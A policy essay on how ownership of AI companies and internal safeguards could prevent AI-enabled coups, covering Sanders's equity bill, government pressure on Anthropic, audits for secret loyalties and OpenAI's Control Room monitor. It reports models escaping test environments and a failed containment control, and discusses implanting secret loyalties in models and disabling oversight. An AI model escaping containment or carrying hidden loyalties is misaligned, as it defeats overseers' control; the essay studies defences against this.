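On 5 June, Trump suggested to reporters that "pieces" of the AI companies "could be given to the American public", making the public a partner in them (transcript in Senate Democrats, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One*, 2026). He cited the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel as a precedent, but gave no size or legal form for the new stakes. He also said he expected all the big AI companies at the White House the following week. *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that nobody had scheduled such a meeting by 9 June and that Anthropic had not discussed equity with the government.

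The idea apparently came from OpenAI. *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites reports that Sam Altman had suggested donating shares to start a fund like the Public Wealth Fund OpenAI proposed in April. According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI's fund would invest in developers of advanced models and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to households.

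Industry sources told Fortune (2026) that the donated stakes might be between 1% and 5%. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI might give the government 5%, with other AI developers contributing similar stakes. The shares could go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

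Sanders put his plan into a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in new shares, on companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, the chips and equipment for them, or advanced robotics. The tax would give a federal fund 50% of every class of a company's shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Businesses such as Alphabet would have 90 days to separate their AI operations from everything else.

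| Proposal | Size of stake | How the public gets it | Who holds it | Votes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's partnership | No figure | Companies give shares | Undecided | Undecided | No agreement announced |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | No fixed figure | Possibly donated shares | A public fund | Undecided | Not created |
| Altman's reported suggestion | 5% of OpenAI, and similar stakes in other developers | Donation | Perhaps a fund or citizens' own accounts | Undecided | No agreement announced |
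| Sanders's bill | 50% of every class of share | A tax paid in new shares | A federal fund under seven commissioners | Yes, cast by the commissioners | Not passed |

The Senate sent Sanders's bill to its Finance Committee on 18 June, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists him as the only sponsor. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

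### Half of the votes at Anthropic

A 5% stake would have very little voting power. At OpenAI, the Foundation would still appoint every director. At Anthropic, a 5% stake held in Class A shares would carry roughly 3% of the general vote.

Sanders's bill would have a much larger effect. Read literally, it would make Anthropic issue the fund a second copy of the founders' controlling Class F share and double the number of Class A shares. If the two Class F shares divided their 50.1% of the general vote equally, the fund would have:

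½ × 50.1% + ½ × 49.9% = 50%

The founders would have about 29% of the votes, including those from their own Class A shares, and the other shareholders about 21%. The fund could therefore defeat any resolution by itself, and it would win any vote if at least one other shareholder supported it or didn't vote. If a chief executive were building a secret loyalty into Anthropic's models, the founders could no longer protect him by outvoting everyone else.

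But the bill covers every class of share, including the class that lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. If the fund held half of that class, the trustees might be unable to replace a director without the fund's agreement. The bill would give the public a say by taking power from trustees whom neither the founders nor the president appoints.

### What the government can do without shares

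The government can already put heavy pressure on an AI company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

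The courts disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

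That reasoning is worrying when it comes to coups by the government, because a company that can stop its models from helping with an illegal order has the kind of influence that the government described as a risk.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

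These powers could help an honest government stop a plot by company leaders, but they could also help a president punish a company that refused to join his own plot. In both cases the government would act openly and the company could challenge it in court, although Anthropic's experience shows that the company might not win.

### Intel and US Steel

The government's existing stakes in companies give it very different amounts of power. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, paid mostly with grants it had already promised the company. Intel described the government as a passive owner, with no board seat or special right to information. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which makes it harder for other shareholders to challenge the company's leaders.

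Trump claimed in June 2026 that the purchase had made about $50 billion. In July, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) valued the stake at five times what the government had paid.

The US government has power over US Steel but no claim on its profits. It received one special share in June 2025 as a condition for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. US Steel's charter requires the president's consent to move its headquarters, shift production abroad or close certain plants. The charter names Trump personally for as long as he is president. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the administration had used the share to stop US Steel from winding down work at a plant in Illinois.

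A veto like the one used to save jobs in Illinois could also help a president seize power. If it covered an AI company's contracts or senior appointments, he could withhold his consent until the company trained its models to obey him. He would need only one share for this, so limiting the size of the government's stake would not prevent it.

### A check on executives or a tool for the president

If the government held a voting stake in an AI company, officials could use it to elect directors who would remove a chief executive plotting a coup, but they could also use it to remove one who refused to help a president carry out a coup. The Russian government used its stake in Gazprom against a television channel, and Hitler's government inherited a controlling stake in Germany's largest steel producer.

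Shares would also let a president act more quietly. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic, it had to use a law and defend its decision in court. Shareholders, by contrast, can usually vote out a director without giving a reason. A president who controlled the fund's votes might need only one conversation to pressure a chief executive, who would know that the fund could vote against the company's directors at the next election.

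Sanders's fund would give one commission half the votes at every large AI company, and at many of the companies that supply their chips and data centres. The bill would forbid the commission from coordinating competition between these companies, but somebody who captured the commission would have influence over all of them.

Nonvoting shares would give the government income without control, but they would not restrain the company's leaders or the president. They might also make the government more reluctant to regulate. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market critic quoted by The Financial Express, fears the government would focus on making its investment pay off instead of protecting the public. Axios notes that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

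### Supporters and critics on the left and right

Sanders argues that the public should own half of the companies because they trained their models on the work of millions of writers, artists and scientists. He also argues in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) that the public must be able to slow AI down. Wilkins and Tucker similarly support public ownership as a way for people to influence how a few companies change work and public debate. They criticise Trump for taking stakes in more than two dozen companies with hardly any public discussion.

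Some of Trump's supporters share these worries. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Steve Bannon's programme has attacked AI companies for giving so much power to a few unelected technologists. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, opposes Sanders's bill but acknowledged that it appeals even to conservatives (Ma, 2026).

Other Republicans have called Trump's stakes communism, while the left-wing economist Robert Reich has likened them to Nazism. Both sides have reason to fear a president who can reward and punish companies as an owner, though neither label helps much in judging a minority stake. Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. The media scholar Zuckerman warns in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic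 told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win the administration's favour.

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, prefers to tax the companies. If the aim is only to share income, a tax is a strong alternative to shares without votes. The government would still have a conflict of interest because it would benefit from higher AI profits, but it wouldn't lose billions of dollars whenever an investigation lowered a share price. However, a tax wouldn't give the public a vote on who runs the companies. That vote is the part of Sanders's plan most directly relevant to a coup by company leaders.

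### Keeping a fund out of politics

Norway's government fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, shows how a state can own many shares without running the companies. It manages over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen by Zuckerman's calculation. Finance ministry rules require it to invest only outside Norway and bar it from holding more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company. The central bank manages the fund and votes its shares to protect long-term returns. It normally publishes its votes five days before a company's meeting.

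These limits also stop the fund from restraining a powerful executive by itself. In November 2025 it voted its stake of about 1% in Tesla against a pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but more than three-quarters of the votes cast were in favour.

The fund's ban on owning Norwegian shares may matter even more than the 10% limit. A Norwegian prime minister who captured the fund would gain some influence over companies in California but none over companies at home. An American fund that owned shares in American AI companies would lack this protection.

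A legislature that can protect a fund's independence can also remove it. Norway's parliament supervises the country's fund and can change its rules. In the same month as the Tesla vote, it suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while the government reviewed them, partly because the rules might have forced the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

The United States has used independent trustees before. After the government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it put a stake of nearly 80% in a trust, and three trustees voted the shares. Sanders's bill would instead create a commission within the Treasury. The president would choose its seven members from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, and the president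 could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down similar protection from removal for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of such commissions if they exercise executive power. On the same day, the court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

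A judge might treat voting the shares as investment rather than executive power, but a new commission inside the Treasury would lack the Federal Reserve's history. If the commissioners' protection from dismissal failed, a president could dismiss any who opposed him. The bill sets no minimum number of commissioners for a decision, so he might dismiss six and leave one ally to vote half of the shares in every large AI company.

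Congress could make that harder by requiring a minimum number of members to take part in any decision and more than a simple majority to approve it. The Congressional Research Service mentions both rules as options for other commissions. If five of the seven members had to agree, the four from the president's party could not act alone. If the president dismissed the other three, the commission could not make decisions until the Senate confirmed replacements. That would protect the companies from the president, but it would also prevent the commission from removing a chief executive who was plotting a coup.

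Congress cannot solve this by taking over the dismissals, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not keep the power to remove officials who carry out the law. The bill's lists also come only from the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, so a president whose party controlled both houses would choose from names supplied by his allies. The minority party should be able to supply some of the names.

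Another possibility is to divide the shares among state-run funds. Six states already run funds that together manage more than $300 billion. A president cannot dismiss their trustees, and a plotter would have to win over several state governments instead of one commission. Some states would still follow a president of their own party.

The government could also pass the votes on to citizens. Individual American investors usually vote only about 30% of their shares, according to the voting-services company Broadridge. If citizens controlled Sanders's half of Anthropic and voted at that rate, they would cast 15% of the general vote, and the founders could outvote them with their 29% even if those citizens all voted the same way.

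The fund could solve the turnout problem by casting unused votes in the same proportions as the votes citizens cast. But a national vote would take weeks to organise, and evidence of a secret loyalty might be too technical or sensitive to publish. Many people would probably follow their party, which would help a popular president. Having citizens elect the fund's trustees for long, overlapping terms might work better than having them vote on every dispute.

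### Dividends when labour matters less

Even a fund that never influenced a company could pay dividends, which might help citizens resist a coup if AI had replaced most workers. But the payments would have to be much larger than current proposals would provide. Sanders's office estimates that his proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would distribute $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. To pay everyone $15,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need about $102 trillion. If the companies in Sanders's plan gave 5% of their shares instead of 50%, each person would receive about $100 a year. If only OpenAI gave 5%, each person would receive just over $6 a year, based on the company's $852 billion valuation.

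The companies might become many times more valuable if AI replaced most workers, so these figures don't rule out dividends replacing wages. But under Sanders's bill, Congress would decide each year how much to pay out, and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of sending cheques. People would depend for their income on a government that a plotter might control.

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Politicians can reduce it even when the fund has plenty of money. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year.

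A ruler might also use payments to discourage opposition. In 2011, as protests brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on jobs, housing and benefits. The monarchy survived, though the money was probably only one reason.

Shares in citizens' own accounts would give them more independence than an annual payment from Congress, because a new government would have to interfere with property they already had. But people could sell their shares, as many Russians did, so the rules might have to limit sales. Governments can also freeze accounts. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protesting truckers, without first going to court. Two years later, a judge ruled that its use of those powers had been unreasonable. A plotter could fairly easily freeze the accounts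 of a few hundred opponents, but taking the shares of a hundred million households would anger many of his own supporters.

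## Limits on who can use the models, and oversight inside the company

A public fund with half the votes at an AI company could help remove a chief executive who was plotting a coup, but the plot might advance while the fund's commissioners gathered evidence. The company can obstruct a plot more directly by training its models to refuse certain orders, recording what its executives ask for, and requiring several people to approve a training run. These checks work no matter who owns the shares, as long as the chief executive can't disable them.

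### Obstacles at each step of a plot

A chief executive whose company has automated most of its research might want its next model to be secretly loyal to him. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that would obstruct him at several points.

Someone inside the company who wants to use its AI systems to seize power has to start by asking them for help, and they might refuse. Davidson and colleagues want companies to write this refusal into the model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and guides its training. A rule to obey the law might not be enough, because inserting a secret loyalty into a model isn't necessarily illegal, so they also want a separate rule against helping anyone insert one or get around the company's security.

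Honest researchers sometimes make similar requests. For example, people who study how to detect hidden aims train models that have them. Models could help with such work while the company logs the requests, and reviewers could later compare each one with the requester's official duties. The logs would also help reviewers find a plot that no single conversation reveals. For example, months of requests might show that an executive was planning more than a legal lobbying campaign.

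Davidson and colleagues suggest that the projects using the most compute, such as training an advanced model, should need approval from more people. If each of three approvers has a 20% chance of going along with a plot, and they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the chief executive picked them for their loyalty, that chance could be close to 100%, and adding a fourth loyal approver wouldn't help.

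The company could also have different teams control different stages of development and have several people review all the code. Davidson and colleagues would keep human teams in these positions even after AI could do everything. When training ends, the company would take a digital fingerprint of the model and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the model.

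A fingerprint can't show whether the model was sound to begin with, so the model also needs an audit for hidden aims, preferably by outsiders. The auditors would examine the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and its change history. A separate team would try to plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions, to test whether all these defences work together.

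| Safeguard | Risk factor it mainly addresses | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against helping with coups | AI workforce loyal to one leader | Models refuse illegal orders even from the top |
| Approval by several people | All three | One person can't start a dangerous project alone |
| Logging of internal use | Secret loyalties and exclusive access | Others can find out what leaders use the models for |
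| Separation of duties | Secret loyalties | Nobody controls the whole of a model's development |
| Audits | Secret loyalties | Investigators may find a loyalty before armed forces use the model |
| Access for staff and auditors | Exclusive access | Leaders lose their advantage over the people checking them |
| Independent boards | All three | Directors can stop an executive from removing other checks |
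| Protection for staff who report wrongdoing | All three | Warnings can get out when other checks fail |

A president attempting a coup might command military robots openly, so searching the robots for a secret loyalty wouldn't help. Davidson and colleagues suggest splitting command among many officers, or requiring several officials to approve orders to large groups of robots, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. They also suggest off-switches that don't depend on the robots' AI and, more tentatively, a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. With these measures, a president would again need some of the human supporters that automation makes unnecessary.

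### Rules against helping to seize power

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that the existing rules for AI behaviour weren't designed to prevent coups. The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help people concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It also compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such power grabs have traditionally needed. OpenAI's Model Spec is less specific, but it rules out using the company's models to erode participation in civic processes.

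The rule in Anthropic's constitution applies to the company's chief executive as much as to a customer. But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its generally available models, and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution or train a model without it.

Somebody also has to interpret such rules when a crisis makes it unclear who is breaking the law. If models follow what the people who wrote a rule intended, those people could have intentions that others can't see in the text. If models defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If models judge for themselves, they might accept a loophole that no reasonable official would. Davidson and colleagues don't settle on any of these approaches, but they recommend testing models on a very large number of unusual cases, including absurd ones, before relying on them.

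### One user, a few users or everyone

Keeping a dangerous capability secret can protect the public from terrorists and foreign enemies, but it can also make a coup more likely. Davidson and colleagues compare how these two risks vary with who has access to the capability.

| Who can use a dangerous capability | Risk of a coup | Risk that it spreads to terrorists or foreign enemies |
|---|---|---|
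| One person or group | Very high | Low while access stays secure |
| Several trusted parties that monitor each other | Lower | Limited |
| Everyone | Lower, because nobody has exclusive access | High if the capability is dangerous in many hands |
| Nobody | Low only if nobody can get past the safeguards | Low on the same condition |

The risk of a coup is greatest when only one actor can use the models. Denying access to everyone can lead to this situation, because an insider who gets past the safeguards would have exclusive access.

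How widely AI should be shared depends on the capability. Davidson and colleagues would restrict access to military AI and have several government bodies oversee it. Hacking tools would go first to the people who secure critical systems. Employees and auditors would share access to the best AI research tools, so that nobody could give an AI a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to find. Most people could use AI for political and strategic advice, because it's useful to many of them and dangerous mainly when only one side has it.

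Selling shares in an AI company does not give more people access to its models. A company could have ten million shareholders and still let only its chief executive use its strongest model.

### Who received Anthropic's Mythos models

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and decided it was too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic's staff and a small group of customers could use it. Anthropic later gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model.

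Giving the model to defenders first is close to what Davidson and colleagues recommend. It could make a coup harder if the plotters planned to hack military or government systems. But Anthropic chose the partners itself, without agreed public rules on who should qualify. Davidson and colleagues would also want several parties to monitor the defenders, since someone who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of fixing it.

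Owning shares didn't give anyone a right to use Mythos. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest owners, but they were useful to Glasswing because they run computer systems that many others depend on. An ordinary investor who now buys Class A shares gets a vote but can't see what Anthropic's executives do with its strongest models.

Anthropic later relaxed the restrictions somewhat. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This gives the public most of the model's general abilities, including those useful for strategy.

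Anthropic designed these limits to stop outsiders from misusing its models, and the limits don't restrict its own executives. Governments can also narrow access, as the Commerce Department did in June when it made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days. A withdrawal like that could increase the risk of a coup if the company's leaders or the government kept using the models after everyone else lost access.

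### OpenAI's 35-second stop

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The breakout was an urgent reason to strengthen internal controls, and in August OpenAI slowed some of its training and adopted stricter monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that staff now have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is a false alarm before the work stops.

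These measures didn't prevent another escape in September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment and a control meant to stop it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI again paused training its most advanced models. It now trains them without live internet access and reviews each one before staff can use it and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

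OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on its research computers and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next tries to run a model, the computers check its permission and refuse. The delay comes from a temporary store of permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse all such requests until it works again.

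OpenAI built Control Room mainly to stop AI systems that misbehave. It could also stop a chief executive's secret training run if someone willing to defy him could give the order. But the system also covers the jobs that researchers use to evaluate models, so a plotter who controlled it could shut down an investigation. It would be safer to let any one of several independent people halt a suspicious training run, but require more than one of them to halt an audit.

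OpenAI's leaders have the final say over many of its other safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends protections for advanced models, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before advanced training continues, though the company treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. The committee could examine such documents instead of relying only on the chief executive's assurances.

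OpenAI's policy for complying with AI laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers less of what happens inside the company. It applies to released models, and to internal use only in some cases where a model might escape oversight. The risks that OpenAI lists include hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a chief executive made an obedient model secretly loyal to himself, that wouldn't fit easily into any of these categories.

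### What an outside evaluator learned at Anthropic

Anthropic let an independent AI evaluator, METR, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR, which took no payment, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

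One estimate is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Faster progress matters for coup risk because if a company pulls far ahead of its rivals, its leaders have more exclusive access to the most capable models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders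 have to trust METR's judgment.

The access was still valuable. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where it considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

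METR has also criticised Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small. A shareholder who read only Anthropic's reports would have had much less reason to doubt them.

But METR was measuring research speed, not searching models for secret loyalties, and Anthropic had invited it in. A chief executive planning a coup could decline the next review, though refusing might alarm the board, especially if outside reviews had become routine.

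### Protection for staff who report wrongdoing

Employees may notice things that a visiting evaluator misses, such as a colleague's unexplained training run. Davidson and colleagues call for secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation, in case other forms of transparency fail. They also suggest that AI systems should alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts would matter more if AI replaced the employees who might have spoken up.

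California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of advanced AI to punish certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors and officers at least every quarter, except that a report does not go to anyone accused in it. That exception could help an engineer report the chief executive safely.

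But three months is a long time to wait during a coup plot. The Act also defines a catastrophe largely by deaths, injuries and damage, so an engineer who found a secret loyalty that hadn't yet harmed anyone might not be sure of protection. The law could name secret loyalties and let staff take evidence of one directly to the independent directors and an outside regulator.

### Faster and better informed, but easier to remove

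Direct checks work much faster than shareholders can, and the people who operate them usually know more than shareholders do. But company leaders can often remove these checks.

| Check | Built mainly against | Speed | Information behind it | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | AI systems that misbehave | Up to 35 seconds after a decision | Records of running models | OpenAI's leaders |
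| Anthropic's limits on Mythos | Outside attackers | Before an outsider gets access | Anthropic's own judgment | Anthropic's leaders |
| Anthropic's constitution | Misuse by anyone, including Anthropic | During a request | What the model can tell about the request | Anthropic's leaders |
| METR's review | Mistaken or misleading company claims | Eleven weeks | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic, by refusing access |
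| Shareholder vote | Directors the owners distrust | Usually weeks or months | Public filings and news | Hard to abolish, but founders may outvote the rest |

A chief executive may be able to end an audit programme quickly, but he can't cancel shareholders' voting rights as quickly, because the law and the company's charter protect them. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority who want more power may remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

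An executive can often find a respectable reason to remove safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% of the company's compute, so without it the company could do 25% more of its other work on the same computers. Davidson and colleagues therefore want safeguards to use as few resources as possible, because someone plotting a coup would then have more trouble justifying their removal.

They accept that a powerful leader might dismantle many protections, but still expect those protections to help. Someone who might be tempted by an easy chance to seize power may never plan to do so without one. Leaders also have a selfish reason to support safeguards before anyone knows who would benefit from a coup, since a rival might attempt one.

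Legal requirements would be harder for a company to drop than voluntary commitments. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt a policy of that kind. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledged that leading AI developers "largely set their own rules" and called for binding national rules and independent checks. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

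A president plotting a coup might use such evaluators to pressure the company. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors and members of Congress from all the major parties to receive information too. They also want contracts that let either the company or the government veto especially dangerous uses. If the models enforce the contract's limits, officials can't lift those limits on their own.

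### Why the checks still need a board

Many of these safeguards depend on someone with authority over the chief executive. A chief executive might propose ending separation of duties because a competitor is catching up, and the safety staff who object may work for him. Independent directors can refuse, and they can dismiss him if he goes ahead. A company's charter could require a vote of the independent directors and notice to an outside auditor before anyone ends logging, audits or approval rules.

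Ownership can determine who those directors are. Anthropic's trust can choose most of its board without the founders' approval, whereas OpenAI's chief executive sits on the board of the foundation that chooses the company's directors. Public shareholders with enough votes could help protect a company's safeguards by replacing directors who let an executive remove those safeguards. A decision to cancel the audits would be reason enough to replace them, without proof that anyone was planning a coup. Unlike a secret loyalty, such a decision is something the company could easily be required to disclose within days.

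Direct checks could also make the board's decisions easier to enforce. This is especially true of Davidson and colleagues' rule that AI systems shouldn't help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. Suppose the directors dismiss a chief executive, who then orders the company's AI systems to keep working for him and lock the investigators out. Systems that follow this rule would refuse, and the dismissal would take effect. But if he has already retrained them, they might obey him. To prevent that, the directors would need regular audits and fingerprint checks long before the dispute, while they could still act on a changed model.

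## Computing power and frontier models held by several independent parties

If a chief executive has retrained his company's models to obey him, the directors may have no AI left that they can trust. They could ask a competitor to examine the models, but only if it has AI of similar strength. Spreading one company's shares among a million people would not create such a competitor, though one could exist even if a few people owned all the companies.

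### One company with a million owners, or five with one owner each

Imagine a company that has a million shareholders with equal votes and controls all the compute for advanced AI. Its AI systems do the work of 100 million people. Now imagine five companies, each wholly owned by its founder and each with a fifth of that compute, enough to do the work of 20 million people.

The company's million shareholders can vote to remove a chief executive who is plotting a coup. If they find out too late, or he ignores them, nobody else has AI strong enough to expose AI systems secretly loyal to him or keep his hackers out. A plotter among the five founders would have no shareholders to fear, but his competitors would have 80 million AI workers between them and a strong motive to stop him. In the interview that Qureshi summarised, Hadshar accepted that people at AI companies behind the leader would lose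 out from an extreme concentration of power, whereas a plotter's own shareholders might profit.

But having more companies also means having more people who could attempt a coup. Suppose each chief executive has a 5% chance of attempting one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attempt is 5% with one company and 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, with five. If an attempt would succeed half the time when there is only one company, the risk of a successful coup is 2.5%. Five companies are safer than one only if competition cuts each attempt's chance of success to below about 10%.

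That seems achievable if the five have similar capabilities and the armed forces use models from several of them. It seems unlikely if one founder supplies all the military's AI, because the others would have no access to those systems. The founders might also plot together, since five people can keep a secret more easily than a million.

The comparison between one company and five is closer on the government route. If there is only one company, a president who needs models that obey him has no alternative supplier, so the company's refusal would be a serious obstacle if the courts protected its right to refuse. With five companies, he needs only one to cooperate. If each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Bostrom similarly points out that when one company declines to build a harmful product, a competitor may build it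 instead.

However, the company that cooperates would give the president only a fifth of the leading compute. Congress, the courts and state governments could still use the other four companies' models to investigate him or defend their own computers. Five companies therefore offer better protection than one if the president can't seize or intimidate them all, and if the armed forces must buy from several. Each company could also have many shareholders, so a country can have both competition and wide ownership.

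### How competitors could check one another

In the summer of 2025, the competitors Anthropic and OpenAI ran small-scale tests of each other's publicly available models for problems such as willingness to help with misuse, and published the results. A search for secret loyalties would need much more access, including to the training data and the model's internal workings, which companies guard as trade secrets. The government could provide a secure building where one company's auditing models examine another's system and only the findings leave. Two competitors should audit each system separately, since an auditing model might have a secret loyalty too.

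Davidson and colleagues fear that a company far ahead of its competitors could become the main supplier of AI for developing weapons, and the only organisation with enough expertise to check that AI. They want armed forces to buy from several independent providers. But a plotter who controlled a fifth of an army's robots might win if the rest did nothing, as small forces have in past coups. The other suppliers' robots would therefore need lawful orders to defend the government.

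Having several suppliers can also make one company's refusal to cooperate less effective. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When it later fell out with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance, it could turn to the other three. For one company's refusal to matter, all the suppliers would need the same contractual ban on helping with a coup.

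### Five developers, and five owners of the chips

The compute behind the leading models was spread fairly evenly among their developers at the end of 2025. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated how much compute each of five developers used for research, training and running models, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

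| Developer | Compute in December 2025, in H100 chips | Likely range | Part of the five developers' total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

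A common measure of concentration is the sum of the companies' squared shares. Here it is about 0.22, the same as for 4.5 companies of equal size, so the real industry was close to the imaginary one with five. Together, these developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

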